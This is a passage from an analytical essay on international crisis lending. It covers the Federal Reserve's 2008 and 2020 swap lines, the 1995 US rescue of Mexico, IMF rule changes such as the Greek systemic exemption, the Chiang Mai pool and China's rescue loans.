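The IMF came up throughout the discussion, partly because it was about to open a rival source of money, the Short-Term Liquidity Facility, which would lend quickly and with few conditions to countries with good policies. Bernanke had spoken that morning to Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the IMF's Managing Director, and they had agreed that the two kinds of lending were complementary. They planned to announce both on 29 October, after the IMF's Board approved the facility. Bernanke told the committee that this would "create an impression of cooperation and coordination".

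Plosser suggested sending all other countries to the IMF first, with the Federal Reserve as a possible backstop. He would have preferred that even the four countries with swap lines rely on the IMF's new facility and their own reserves. Bernanke objected that the IMF's resources were very limited. Sheets added that it could lend at most about $250 billion, and needed special arrangements with member countries to reach even that. The four swap lines totaled $120 billion, nearly half that amount. If the Federal Reserve supplied dollars to the largest potential borrowers, the IMF would have more left for everyone else.

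That was a good reason for the Federal Reserve to provide some of the money, but it didn't explain why the four countries should be spared an IMF programme. Their own wishes influenced that decision. Sheets said they no longer saw themselves as clients of the IMF and would rather manage alone than borrow from it. Fisher thought that going to the IMF would be beneath the dignity of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding leader. Most governments dislike borrowing from the IMF, but these four had the Federal Reserve as an alternative.

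The new IMF facility also made it easier for the Federal Reserve to refuse swap lines to other countries. Sheets told the committee that the facility might limit the "slippery slope", because officials could direct further requests to the IMF. European emerging economies could try the ECB. Geithner expected countries that qualified for neither a swap line nor the new facility to need an ordinary IMF programme with conditions, as Iceland and Hungary did.

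### Who was refused?

Iceland is the only country identified in the transcript as having been refused for a stated reason. It had asked for $1 billion to $2 billion, equal to 5 to 10 percent of its annual output. But its banks owed about $170 billion, so a line of that size would have covered only about 1 percent of their debt, and their creditors had lost confidence in them. Sheets's staff recommended against the line because they thought it would not help.

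When Fisher asked whether other countries had approached the Federal Reserve, Sheets named several, but the published transcript redacts their names. Sheets said his staff had done "everything we possibly can to discourage it". Officials had treated the rich countries differently a month earlier. In the September call, Dudley explained that their central banks had asked for larger lines "with some encouragement on our part".

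Sahasrabuddhe, relying mainly on a book by the economist Eswar Prasad, lists seven countries whose requests failed: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. She warns that the list may be incomplete. The governor of India's central bank later said that one American objection was that people could not freely exchange the rupee for other currencies.

Most of the dollars went to Europe. When borrowing peaked in December 2008 at more than $580 billion, the ECB alone owed over $310 billion. Korea's borrowing never went much above $16 billion, Mexico borrowed $3.2 billion as a precaution, and Brazil and Singapore borrowed nothing.

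### American banks or American allies?

Other researchers have tried to infer the real criteria from which countries got swap lines. Aizenman and Pasricha (2010) studied emerging economies, and Broz (2015) also included rich and developing ones. According to Sahasrabuddhe, both found that a country was more likely to get a swap line if American banks had more money at stake there. Neither found that trade with the United States had a significant effect, although officials told GAO that they generally chose important trading partners or financial centres. McDowell (2012) examined the Federal Reserve's decisions case by case and concluded that it was mainly protecting American banks from defaults abroad.

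This fits the motive officials gave, which was to stop foreign trouble from reaching the United States. But according to Sahasrabuddhe, American banks had more at stake in India than in Brazil, yet Brazil got a swap line and India did not. They had relatively little at stake in Scandinavia, Switzerland and New Zealand, which also got lines. She argues that economic criteria alone cannot explain the choice of the four emerging economies, and that the Federal Reserve preferred countries that let money cross their borders freely.

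To test this, she used a statistical model that estimates an economy's chance of getting a swap line. Her main measure was an index of financial openness running from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). Across 154 economies, with the euro area counted as one, the more open ones were more likely to get a line. The result held when she controlled for inflation and a combined measure of economic importance, which reduced the sample to 129 economies. An otherwise average country had about a 3 percent chance if its openness was below 0.2, and about a 20 percent chance if it was fully open.

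These results are weaker evidence about the four than they appear. Only fourteen central banks in the sample got a line, and ten of them were in rich economies, which tend to be financially open. The Federal Reserve may simply have trusted central banks it knew well. Sahasrabuddhe also had no full list of requests, so she had to treat every country as a candidate, including those that never asked. Her measure of economic importance combines bank exposure with trade, output and the size of the financial system, so the main model cannot isolate the effect of bank exposure.

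Openness helps explain why Brazil, which scored 0.65, got dollars and India, which scored 0.16, did not. But it cannot explain why the Fed refused Chile, whose economy was fully open. Sahasrabuddhe therefore adds a political condition. The four emerging economies that got dollars had gained influence in the bodies managing the crisis and did not challenge American leadership there. Brazil was chairing the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, in 2008, and Korea was due to chair it in 2010. India, by contrast, was calling for reform.

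Her best case is Korea, whose early requests the Federal Reserve had turned down in September. According to an earlier study by Chey (2012), the Fed invited the Bank of Korea to apply days after a G20 summit was announced, and approved the request almost immediately. But the crisis had also spread by then. Bernanke told the committee that emerging economies were now "at a flashpoint", and that the risks to the world economy were higher than a few weeks before. Either the summit or the spread of the crisis could explain the timing.

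The political condition also changes from one country to the next. Singapore was not in the G20, so Sahasrabuddhe points to its seat in a smaller group of financial regulators. She concedes that Mexico did not gain much influence in such bodies, so she cites its long ties with the United States instead. With only four countries to explain, a researcher can nearly always find some political advantage for each. Her claim that American banks were not heavily exposed to Mexico is also surprising, since Citibank owned Banamex, one of Mexico's largest banks.

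Nobody mentioned the G20 during the FOMC's discussion of the four lines, but members may have left such arguments to Paulson and Rice, so their silence doesn't settle whether it influenced the choice. The transcript does suggest that size and financial links narrowed the field to a handful of countries, and that officials then used their judgment, some of it diplomatic, to decide where to stop.

### The same fourteen in 2020

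When the pandemic caused another rush for dollars in March 2020, five of the fourteen central banks already had permanent lines. On 19 March the Federal Reserve reopened temporary lines with the other nine. Australia, Brazil, Korea, Mexico, Singapore and Sweden could borrow up to $60 billion each, and Denmark, Norway and New Zealand up to $30 billion each.

In 2020 the Federal Reserve added no countries and dropped none. The seven countries on Sahasrabuddhe's list of refusals still had no swap line, and neither did China or South Africa. Brazil provides a rough test of her theory. In 2019 she suggested that it might be less likely to get a line in the next crisis, because it had restricted capital inflows for several years and was becoming more assertive in world trade talks. Brazil's line in 2020 was twice as large as its line in 2008.

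Precedent seems a simpler explanation for the 2020 list, though one hedged prediction about one country can't refute the theory. The Federal Reserve had lent to these central banks before and could copy the old agreements. Leaving out one of the fourteen during a panic could also have made investors think something was wrong there. If precedent does explain the list, the choices made in October 2008, under time pressure and with some admitted arbitrariness, determined who got help twelve years later.

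The excluded countries still needed dollars. On 31 March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced the FIMA repo facility, which would let foreign central banks borrow against their Treasuries instead of selling them into a strained market. Rosengren had suggested something similar in 2008. The Federal Reserve still had to approve each user, but it no longer had to judge whether a country was important enough for a swap line. As in 2008, it was protecting a domestic market as well as helping foreign central banks.

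### A bypass that broke no rules

The Federal Reserve did not need the IMF's permission to open swap lines with foreign central banks. American law lets it trade currencies with them, and IMF members have never promised to lend to each other only through the IMF. In 1995, President Clinton announced an IMF loan before the IMF's directors had voted on it. In 2008 there was no IMF vote to pre-empt, and the IMF's Managing Director supported the swap lines.

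The Federal Reserve's swap lines bypassed multilateral institutions because one national committee decided who got dollars. The committee's ten voters in October 2008 were five members of the Federal Reserve's Board and five presidents of its regional banks. They were responsible for the American economy, and none had the job of representing Chile or India. Most of their arguments were about American markets, the safety of the Federal Reserve's money and how many more requests would follow.

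A country that asks the IMF for help can point to published lending rules and turn to a director who represents it, although the IMF's Board is hardly neutral and also gives the United States more influence than any other country. The Federal Reserve published its criteria for the four emerging economies only when it announced that it had chosen them. Sheets promised that officials could be "very, very blunt" in telling a country why they had refused it, but they would do so in private, and the country could not appeal.

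## Did the rescues work?

Mexico repaid everything it borrowed from the United States in 1995, and foreign central banks repaid everything they drew from the Federal Reserve's swap lines in 2008 and 2020. The loans turned out to be safe, but repayment doesn't show they were needed, since a borrower that could have coped alone would also have repaid. It is harder to know what would have happened without the money, but researchers can answer that question much better for the swap lines than for Mexico.

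### Mexico's recession and recovery

The peso recovered only after Mexico tightened its budget on 9 March 1995, more than five weeks after President Clinton announced the rescue. It gained 18 percent on 10 March, according to the IMF's official history.

Mexico's recession still got worse. Output fell by about 6 percent in 1995, and unemployment peaked at 8 percent in August. Very high interest rates weakened the banks so badly that the government had to intervene on a large scale, as Lawrence Summers acknowledged in the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of the Treasury Robert Rubin* (1997). The rescue protected the foreign owners of the country's dollar-linked debt much better than it protected Mexican workers.

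Foreign lenders came back to Mexico quickly. A Mexican development bank borrowed abroad as early as April 1995, according to Brookings. The White House's *Emergency Support Program for Mexico Concludes Successfully and Ahead of Schedule* (1997) reports that Mexico took seven months to return to the international markets, compared with seven years after its 1982 crisis. Mexico raised more than $16 billion in those markets in 1996, and unemployment had fallen to 3 percent by the end of 1997.

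Mexico used its new access to private loans to repay the United States. It had repaid $3 billion of short-term loans by January 1996, and it repaid another $7 billion that August after a bond issue that the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Plans Early U.S. Loan Repayment* describes as one of the largest by any government. The last $3.5 billion followed in January 1997, more than three years early. Mexico had reason to hurry, because the American loans were expensive and tied up its oil revenue. Officials expected private loans to save about $50 million a year in interest (Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Plans to Repay Much of U.S. Bailout 2 Years Early*). Mexico also repaid the IMF $1.5 billion ahead of schedule in January 1997 (IMF's *Camdessus Welcomes Advance Repayment of Loans by Mexico* (1997)) and the rest by August 2000.

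The White House announced that American taxpayers had made a net gain of nearly $580 million on the loan to Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Makes Early Payoff on U.S. Loan* reports that the government earned $1.4 billion in interest, $580 million more than it would have earned on US Treasury notes. That extra interest was payment for taking a risk. If there had been a one in ten chance in February 1995 that Mexico would default and the United States would lose half of the $13.5 billion it lent, the expected loss would have been $675 million, more than the gain. Taxpayers came out ahead partly because Mexico did not default. The same caution applies to the "tens of millions" in profit that the US Treasury Secretary announced when Argentina repaid a later loan (Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

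### How much did the money achieve?

Twice, investors seem to have reacted more to Mexican policy than to the amount of money on offer. The peso jumped on 10 March, four days before the US Treasury paid out its first $3 billion. In October and November, investors began to leave again, even though $7.5 billion of the American credit was still available, because they worried that President Zedillo might drop the IMF programme and start spending. Still, the IMF's first $7.8 billion had helped Mexico pay its debts in February, and if the government had defaulted, it might have had no programme to strengthen in March.

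American officials liked to compare 1995 with 1982, when a smaller package led to years of debt talks. Brookings largely agrees, crediting both the size of the 1995 package and the length of the American loans, most of which Mexico could repay between 1997 and 2000. But it also notes that in 1982 world interest rates were at record levels and the price of oil, which made up 80 percent of Mexico's exports, was falling. By 1995 Mexico's economy was healthier and many more private investors were willing to lend to countries like it. One official at the White House briefing also credited the North American trade agreement, which discouraged Mexico from raising tariffs steeply as it had in the 1980s. Nobody can say how much the bigger package contributed, because there are only two crises to compare and they differed in at least five ways.

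Argentina is another useful comparison because it suffered a run on its banks in early 1995 but had no American loan on the Mexican scale. The IMF lent to it in April, after the government agreed to raise taxes by 2 percent of output. Its economy shrank that year and grew again in 1996, much like Mexico's. Brazil got through the crisis without borrowing from the IMF.

Stanley Fischer of the IMF thought both countries would have been in "extreme difficulty" without the Mexican rescue. If he was right, they also benefited from the rescue, which makes them poor comparisons. The IMF's history leaves open whether the rescue prevented a much wider crisis or whether the contagion would have been mild without it.

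### What the swap lines did to the price of dollars

Use of the Federal Reserve's swap lines peaked at $586 billion in December 2008 and reached $449 billion in May 2020. Until 2011 the Fed usually charged one percentage point above the market rate. That premium on $586 billion comes to about $490 million a month, nearly as much as the Treasury gained in two years from the Mexico rescue.

Economists judge the lines mainly by what banks had to pay for dollars. A European bank that cannot borrow dollars directly can borrow euros and exchange them for dollars, agreeing at the outset on the rate for changing them back. In theory, this costs the same as a dollar loan. When dollars are scarce it costs more, and the difference is the dollar premium.

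Bahaj and Reis (2021), in *Central Bank Swap Lines*, show that a swap line puts a ceiling on this premium. If the premium rose too high, a bank could borrow dollars through its central bank, lend them to other banks in exchange for euros, deposit the euros at the central bank and keep the difference. Competition for that profit would push the premium back down. The ceiling is

swap line's markup over the market dollar rate + (foreign central bank's policy rate − its deposit rate)

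For the British pound, the part in brackets was zero, so the ceiling was simply the markup.

The effect of the swap lines in 2008 is very hard to measure because the Fed opened and enlarged them just as the shortage was getting worse. Bahaj and Reis call the attempt "hopeless" and instead study 30 November 2011, when the Fed unexpectedly cut the markup from 1 percentage point to 0.5. Using almost 290,000 price quotes from the weeks before and after, Bahaj and Reis compared five currencies whose central banks had swap lines with five whose lines had lapsed in 2010. The premium fell by 0.28 percentage points on average relative to the comparison group, and by 0.59 points at the expensive end of the market.

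The main weakness is that this happened during the euro crisis, and the European Central Bank announced a large programme of long-term loans to banks at almost the same time. Without the euro, the average effect drops to 0.21 points. With only European currencies in both groups, it drops to 0.12 points and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The second test is more convincing. From 2016, the premium tended to jump at the end of each quarter, when regulators measured banks' balance sheets. The central banks lent dollars only at weekly auctions, on dates they had set months ahead. The premium rose above the ceiling between auctions and fell back below it once the dollars from the next one arrived. No crisis or policy change was under way that could have confused the result. The test shows that swap lines cap the price of borrowing dollars, but it doesn't show that they saved any banks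 in 2008.

The evidence is thinner for the four emerging economies that got lines in October 2008. Aizenman and Pasricha (2010) compared them with other emerging economies in *Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis*. The day after the announcement, the four currencies rose by about 4 percent on average, while the others fell by 0.15 percent. The effect on borrowing costs was much smaller, and all four currencies later fell below where they had started. The one-day rise is weak evidence that the lines worked, because it covers only four countries, which the Fed had picked partly because they were well run. The later fall doesn't prove that the lines failed, since the world economy was getting worse.

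The pandemic gave researchers a better comparison. In *Central bank swap lines during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Bahaj and Reis (2020) found that the premium on several major currencies jumped on Friday 13 March, a day after the weekly auction paid out. It rose again on Monday, even though the Fed had announced cheaper terms on Sunday, and fell only as the next auction approached. In the Nordic countries and Singapore, the premium fell sharply when the Fed announced new lines, a week before anyone could use them. The offshore Chinese yuan, the Taiwan dollar, the Hong Kong dollar and the Indian rupee, which had no lines, showed no clear improvement over the same two weeks. Bahaj and Reis read these patterns from charts covering four weeks, and China and India are imperfect matches for Sweden or Singapore because they restrict the movement of money.

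Announcing a swap line can help before any dollars are lent. Davis, Bacchetta and Van Wincoop, in *Central bank swaps offer dollar crisis lifeline to non-U.S. banks*, model a run on a foreign bank's dollar debts. In their model, the existence of a swap line can prevent the run, but after a large enough shock only actual lending does. They also found 22 episodes between 2003 and 2022 in which a country's banks lost more than a tenth of their dollar funding in a year. On average the banks lost nearly 20 percent of their dollar funding and cut their dollar assets by about 10 percent. These figures show why banks need a backstop, but not whether swap lines provide a good one.

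### Did the rescues encourage the next crisis?

An ordinary peso bond bought in mid-December 1994 had lost about 45 percent of its dollar value by 30 January 1995. Owners of tesobonos, Mexico's dollar-linked bonds, could still have lost money in a default, but the rescue spared them that loss and Mexico paid them in full.

Critics objected to the Mexican rescue at the time. *Mexico* (Hoskins and Coons 1995), an October paper for the free-market Cato Institute, reported that Mexico had borrowed $17.1 billion by the end of March and had used $14.7 billion of it to redeem public debt, cover withdrawals of dollar deposits and pay off private companies' foreign debts. Hoskins, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, and Coons compared the rescue to deposit insurance, which gives savers little reason to check whether their bank is sound. They predicted that lenders would now chase high returns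 in developing countries with little regard for the risks.

Less than two years later, the Asian crisis seemed to prove them right. Private money had poured into the worst-hit countries in 1996, much of it as short-term loans like those that had caused trouble in Mexico. Because Mexico's rescue had covered private debts as well as government bonds, lenders to Asian banks could hope for similar treatment.

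There are good reasons to doubt that the rescue caused the lending, however. People who owned Mexican shares and peso bonds had lost heavily. Congress had restricted the Treasury's rescue fund, so investors had reason to expect less American help next time. Asian economies were also growing fast, which is enough to attract investors without any promise of a bailout. And investors would hardly have fled Mexico again in the autumn of 1995 if they had believed that Washington would rescue Mexico whatever happened.

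Hoskins and Coons also predicted that Mexico's crisis would return on a larger scale, as it had in each of the previous four presidential election years. It didn't return in 2000. By then Mexico had stopped defending a fixed exchange rate, and it had arranged a new IMF loan before the election as a precaution. The Mexican rescue probably made some lenders less careful, but the case that it caused the Asian crisis rests mostly on the order of events. A proper test would need a group of similar countries that lenders were sure nobody would rescue.

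Defenders of the rescue didn't deny the moral hazard, but they thought a default would be worse and would come much sooner. Some critics, according to GAO, wanted tesobono holders to share the loss instead. Officials rejected this for fear that Mexico would then struggle to attract foreign money. In Korea three years later, creditor banks did have to keep lending, but a government can pressure a few dozen banks much more easily than thousands of bondholders. The moral hazard objection applies to any generous rescue, whoever arranges it, and European directors raised it against the IMF's loan to Mexico as well as the American one.

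Swap lines may create a similar problem among banks. Bahaj and Reis found that after the 2011 rate cut, banks with access to a line bought more dollar corporate bonds, relative both to banks without access and to bonds in other currencies. They count this as a success because it supports American companies. The purchases could equally mean that banks take on more dollar risk when they expect the Fed to help.

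Ding, Lewis and Zeng take the second view in *Intermediated Dollar Lending of Last Resort* (2024, revised December 2025). They argue that swap lines lead foreign banks to borrow and invest more in dollars, while foreign central banks keep smaller dollar reserves. US Treasury securities then end up with private investors, who are more likely to sell in a panic. The share of foreign-held Treasuries owned by private investors did grow during the 2010s, but Ding and colleagues do not claim that the swap lines caused this, and the US government was also issuing far more debt in those years. If they are right, the swap lines make the next dollar shortage larger and increase demand for further Fed lending.

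### Could the IMF have done it alone?

Summers said in 1997 that it was "fortunate that we did not do the experiment" of letting Mexico default. Nobody tried an IMF rescue without the United States either, but the dates show how fast each lender acted.

| Loan | Starting point | Money available | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF to Mexico, 1995 | Management approves the request, 26 January | 6 February | 11 |
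| US Treasury to Mexico, 1995 | Clinton announces the loan, 31 January | 14 March | 42 |
| IMF to Argentina, 1995 | IMF announces a deal, 13 March | Board approves, 6 April | 24 |
| Fed's permanent swap lines, 2020 | New terms announced, 15 March | 19 March | 4 |
| Fed's temporary swap lines, 2020 | Lines announced, 19 March | 30 March at the earliest | 11 |

The starting points differ, so the figures are only a rough guide. Mexico could also draw on short-term American swaps before March. Even so, the IMF delivered the first large sum, while the American contribution of 31 January was mostly a promise. The IMF's speed was partly a response to the collapse of the American guarantee plan. Its $7.8 billion loan was already due to go to the Board on 1 February, but the IMF would normally have paid it in instalments. Its Managing Director, Michel Camdessus, decided to pay it all at once only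 after the plan collapsed. To raise the money, the IMF used currencies from 15 creditor countries and sold $3.7 billion of its own reserve assets.

That promise mattered because of its size. The IMF's full $17.8 billion would have covered less than half of the debt Mexico had coming due, and was well short of the roughly $28 billion Mexico eventually borrowed from official lenders in 1995. The IMF had a standing agreement to borrow more from a group of rich countries. Camdessus briefly considered using it on the morning of 31 January, but dropped the idea because the talks would take too long and the Europeans were sceptical. In those few hours, a purely multilateral rescue could have offered $7.8 billion in cash within a week and perhaps a promise of $10 billion more, which might have been too little. Rubin had warned Clinton that Mexico would probably default within days without American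 help.

The United States couldn't have managed alone either. According to the IMF's history, no government would lend to Mexico without written assurance from the IMF about the country's policies. At the 1997 briefing, the administration called the IMF "absolutely critical".

In 2008 the gap between the IMF's money and the Fed's was much wider. Fed staff thought the IMF could lend at most about $250 billion, less than half of what foreign central banks owed the Fed that December. Only the Fed can create dollars, so no other institution could have replaced it. But the Fed could supply dollars under rules that several countries agree on beforehand, including rules on who qualifies.

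The two groups of swap lines in 2020 suggest that speed depends more on preparation than on acting alone. The Fed acted under the same powers in both cases. Central banks with permanent lines and regular auctions could lend dollars four days after the announcement. Those with new lines needed at least eleven days, and Mexico and Korea were still preparing their first auctions at the end of March. In Argentina, most of the delay came from bargaining. The first IMF mission spent more than three weeks in Buenos Aires and left without a deal on taxes.

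Fast action probably helped in all three crises, most clearly in 2020. The claim that only unilateral action could have been fast is much weaker. On 31 January 1995 the IMF's directors took about an hour to let Camdessus announce a record loan, although they were angry about it and knew the United States was lending too. The IMF lacked a large enough sum that it could commit without asking its members first. By January 1997 governments had negotiated a new agreement to lend it more in a crisis. When a reporter asked whether the agreement could work as quickly as a president could, officials said yes. However, the governments still had to get authority at home to fund it.

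## How did the IMF and other states respond to being bypassed?

After each of its big rescues, the IMF wrote new rules to cover what it had just improvised. Other states, especially in Asia, looked for sources of dollars that would not depend on Washington or the IMF.

### Rules written after the event

After the Mexican rescue, IMF directors complained that they had had almost no time to read the papers and that the IMF had too little money it could commit quickly. The emergency procedure of September 1995 dealt with the first complaint by setting a timetable. The IMF used this procedure for Thailand, Indonesia and Korea in 1997, for several countries in late 2008 and for Greece in 2010. But it governs only how quickly the Board decides, and governments can still settle the matter among themselves beforehand.

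The money took longer to become available. In 1995 Camdessus won promises of $29 billion from member governments, which offered it through a special lending arrangement instead of a quota increase. Institutional Investor explained that this arrangement left the United States and other major countries in control. The resulting New Arrangements to Borrow took effect only in November 1998, after Thailand, Indonesia, Korea and Russia had needed rescues. The IMF first used them for Brazil that December.

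The IMF also changed its rules on loan size after making loans that exceeded the old limit. Korea's loan of December 1997 was 19 times its quota, when the normal limit was three times, according to *The CMI and CMIM* (Han 2023), a history of Asian financial cooperation. About two weeks later, the IMF created the Supplemental Reserve Facility for countries that suddenly lost investors' confidence. The facility had no fixed ceiling, and borrowers paid a surcharge of 3 to 5 percentage points to encourage quick repayment. The IMF could now make very large loans under its normal rules, but the G7 deputies still chose the amounts.

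In 1999 the IMF introduced Contingent Credit Lines, which well-run countries could arrange before a crisis if they feared contagion from their neighbours. No country ever took one, partly because applying could look like an admission of trouble. The IMF let the scheme lapse in 2003.

The 2002 rules on exceptional access came out of Argentina, where the IMF had kept lending to a government that turned out to be unable to pay its debts. A country now had to pass four tests to borrow above the normal limits:

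- it was under exceptional pressure from money leaving the country;
- its debt was sustainable with high probability;
- it had good prospects of borrowing from private lenders again before its IMF loan fell due;
- its government was able and willing to carry out the programme.

Stone describes the framework as an attempt to reconcile the formal rules with informal practice. The debt test was its strongest constraint. If a country failed the test, the IMF was supposed to withhold a large loan until private creditors had accepted losses, which gave staff a reason to say no to a powerful shareholder.

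### Greece, May 2010

By the spring of 2010, Greece could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford, and IMF staff would not say that its debt was sustainable with high probability. Under the 2002 rules, its creditors should have taken losses first. European governments and the ECB opposed this because French and German banks owned a lot of Greek debt, and investors might have abandoned Portugal, Ireland and Spain next. Less than two years after Lehman Brothers failed, American officials also feared contagion.

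On 2 May, euro area finance ministers announced a €110 billion package for Greece, including €30 billion from the IMF. The IMF's Board voted a week later, under the same pressure it had faced over Mexico in 1995. The IMF loan was more than 32 times Greece's quota, a record at the time.

IMF staff got around the debt test by changing it in the same document that asked for the loan. A short passage allowed the IMF to lend without a high probability that the borrower's debt was sustainable, if there was a high risk that the crisis would spread internationally. This "systemic exemption" applied to any future borrower as well as Greece, yet directors received no separate paper on it. The IMF's evaluation office later found that the change had skipped the careful review such decisions normally get, and that management's early consultation with the Board had been perfunctory. The Board approved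 the loan despite a warning from Brazil's director that it might bail out Greece's private creditors, mostly European banks, more than Greece.

In March 2012, private bondholders accepted a cut of more than half in the face value of their Greek bonds. Holders of bonds that matured earlier had already received full repayment, much of it from official loans. The IMF also used the exemption for Ireland and Portugal. It abolished the exemption in January 2016, a month after the US Congress made repeal a condition of approving a long-delayed quota increase.

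The 2002 rule therefore failed in the kind of case it was written for. There is a serious defence of what the IMF did, since in May 2010 the euro area had no rescue fund, many banks were still weak, and a Greek default could have set off a second panic. But those were reasons to debate an exemption openly, which the Board could have done at any time in the previous eight years. The rule was useful in one way, because it required staff to put in writing that Greece did not clearly pass. Stone had concluded from earlier crises that changing the IMF's formal procedures would do little to improve how it handled big crises. He recommended publishing internal documents afterwards so that outsiders could see who had pressed for what.

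The Greek case also shows that powers other than the United States can commit the IMF before its Board votes. European governments had protested when the United States did this fifteen years earlier. In the Greek case, euro area governments supplied nearly three quarters of the money, European countries held about a third of the IMF's votes, and a Frenchman, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, ran the IMF.

Large loans have continued to strain the IMF's rules since 2016. In 2018 the IMF approved $50 billion for Argentina, later raised to $57 billion, although staff again could not call the debt sustainable with high probability. The revised rules allowed such a loan under certain conditions. Argentina restructured its debt in 2020. In March 2023 the Board changed its rules on lending under exceptionally high uncertainty two weeks before it approved $15.6 billion for Ukraine, but it at least made the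 two decisions separately.

### Credit lines after 2008

The IMF responded to the Federal Reserve's swap lines by offering well-run countries something similar. Its first attempt, the Short-Term Liquidity Facility of October 2008, attracted no borrowers. In March 2009 the IMF replaced it with the Flexible Credit Line, which lets a country that meets published standards in advance draw a large sum at once, with no further policy conditions. Mexico took the first line in April 2009, for about $47 billion, and Poland and Colombia soon followed.

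No country drew on a Flexible Credit Line until December 2020, when Colombia took about $5.4 billion. A credit line can reassure investors without being used, so the lack of earlier drawings is not evidence of failure. The weakness is that only about half a dozen countries have ever had one. Many governments still find it embarrassing to turn to the IMF. Korea has never taken a line, despite its good record and strong reasons to want insurance.

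When Korea chaired the G20 in 2010, it pushed for a permanent, multilateral network of swap lines, so that countries would know before a crisis whether they could get dollars. This would have required the Federal Reserve to give up some of its discretion, and the Fed had little reason to agree. Opponents also worried about moral hazard. The G20 settled for improvements to the IMF's credit lines, including a new one for countries that narrowly missed the standard for the Flexible Credit Line. In 2013 the Fed and five other central banks made their swap lines permanent, but only with one another.

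### Why the Asian Monetary Fund failed

In August 1997, at the Tokyo meeting that put together Thailand's rescue, Japan had proposed a more ambitious alternative, a $100 billion Asian Monetary Fund made up of reserves from ten economies in Asia and the Pacific. Japan lent Thailand $4 billion for the rescue, as much as the IMF did, and other Asian countries and Australia added $5 billion or more. The United States attended the meeting but contributed nothing, and Japan left it out of the proposed fund on the grounds that it had not helped Thailand.

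Korea and most Southeast Asian governments supported the plan when officials discussed it in Hong Kong that September. The United States and the IMF opposed it, arguing that it would duplicate the IMF's work and create moral hazard. Many European governments suspected that it would lend on softer terms. China and Australia stayed neutral. Han thinks the objections were partly overblown, since the fund was supposed to lend in line with IMF programmes. He also blames poor preparation. Eisuke Sakakibara, the Japanese official behind the plan, later recalled that Japan had lacked contacts with top officials in Beijing and had tried without success to reach them through Hong Kong.

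Washington was clearly concerned about its own influence, because it objected above all to a fund without American membership. It instead offered the Manila Framework Group, a forum that had no money of its own and closed in 2004. But the worry that the fund would lend too easily was also reasonable, because nobody had worked out how it would decide whom to lend to. When Asian governments later designed their own scheme, the likely lenders among them raised the same concern.

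Japan went ahead with its own money in October 1998 and offered $30 billion to five countries hit by the crisis. Part of this came as swap lines, including $2.5 billion for Malaysia, which had turned down IMF help. Japanese money replaced an IMF loan for Malaysia, but by then the worst of the panic had passed, and Malaysia's capital controls already limited how much money could leave.

### Chiang Mai: a pool that nobody has used

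In May 2000, finance ministers from ASEAN (an association of Southeast Asian states), China, Japan and South Korea agreed in Chiang Mai, Thailand, to build a network of swap lines. Unlike the Japanese plan, the network required no new institution, and each central bank kept its own reserves until another country asked for help.

The hardest argument was over how closely to tie the lending to the IMF. Southeast Asian governments wanted little or no connection, but the likely lenders wanted a close one because they doubted they could impose conditions on a neighbour themselves, and a borrower's falling currency would be poor security. China reportedly wanted an IMF programme to be a condition for all of the money. The governments compromised by letting borrowers draw a small share without one, and they have raised that share several times since.

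| Year | Total promised | Share available without an IMF programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $36.5 billion | 10% |
| 2007 | $84 billion | 20% |
| 2010 | $120 billion | 20% |
| 2014 | $240 billion | 30% |
| 2021 | $240 billion | 40% |

Under the original network, a country in trouble had to negotiate with each lender separately, and any of them could refuse. In 2010 the members merged the swap lines into a single agreement with weighted voting. Japan and China both wanted to be the largest contributor, so each committed 32 percent of the funds, with China's share including Hong Kong's.

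The sums available to any one country are still modest. Indonesia can borrow up to about $22.8 billion, but only 40 percent of that, or $9.1 billion, without an IMF programme. It had around $150 billion of its own reserves in 2025, and a crisis that used those up would quickly use up the $9.1 billion too.

No member has ever drawn on the pool, even during the pandemic. AMRO (2026), the region's economic research office, says this is partly because the region was resilient and other help was available. That may be true, but Han reports that members also lacked confidence in the earlier network, because it held no money and any lender could back out.

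Members are trying to fix this. On 11 November 2026 they introduced fast loans for emergencies such as natural disasters and pandemics, according to EconoTimes' *Asia’s CMIM Adds Rapid Financing Facility for Sudden External Shocks* (2026). Ministers had agreed to the change two and a half years earlier. Members are also discussing whether to pay money into the pool in advance, which MacroScan thinks would bring the pool closer to an Asian Monetary Fund than anything so far. Governments are still signing separate deals. Japan and Malaysia agreed on a swap line of up to $6 billion in September, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia, Japan sign 6 bln USD currency swap arrangement* (2026).

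### Saving up instead

Most Asian governments trusted their own reserves more. Korea's grew from about $20 billion at the end of 1997 to about $262 billion ten years later. A government can spend its reserves without asking anyone, but it needs approval to borrow from the IMF or the Federal Reserve.

But reserves are expensive. A country that borrows at 5 percent and earns 3 percent on US Treasury securities loses $4 billion a year by holding $200 billion of them, whether or not there is a crisis. Countries also hold much of their reserves in US government debt, so those that save to avoid depending on Washington end up lending to it.

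Even countries that the Federal Reserve helped have built up their own reserves. Since 2007, Britain has doubled its reserves and Sweden and Denmark have more than doubled theirs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. All three had swap lines with the Fed in 2008 and again in 2020. The build-up suggests that they do not want to rely on the Fed alone, though they may just have learned how many dollars their banks can need.

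### China becomes a rescuer

China has built the largest new source of rescue loans. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks and colleagues, 2023) calculates that China lent $240 billion to 22 countries in financial trouble between 2000 and 2021. About $170 billion went through the swap lines of its central bank, the People's Bank of China, and the other $70 billion came mostly from state-owned banks and oil companies. China publishes very little about these loans, so the figures were assembled from sources such as the borrowers' central bank accounts.

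The $240 billion total counts a loan again each time China renews it, so a one-year loan of $1 billion that China renews twice appears as $3 billion. Without renewals, the total is about $100 billion. Chinese rescue lending since 2016 came to about 34 percent of the IMF's commitments with renewals and about 10 percent without them.

Chinese loans cost more than the IMF's or the Fed's. Chinese state banks typically charged 5 percent, while the IMF's rate averaged about 2 percent. China's known swap lines for countries in distress cost 2 to 4 percentage points above the Chinese market rate, whereas the Fed usually charged about a quarter of a point above the dollar rate. The Fed's loans were also short, while borrowers kept China's swap money for three and a half years on average.

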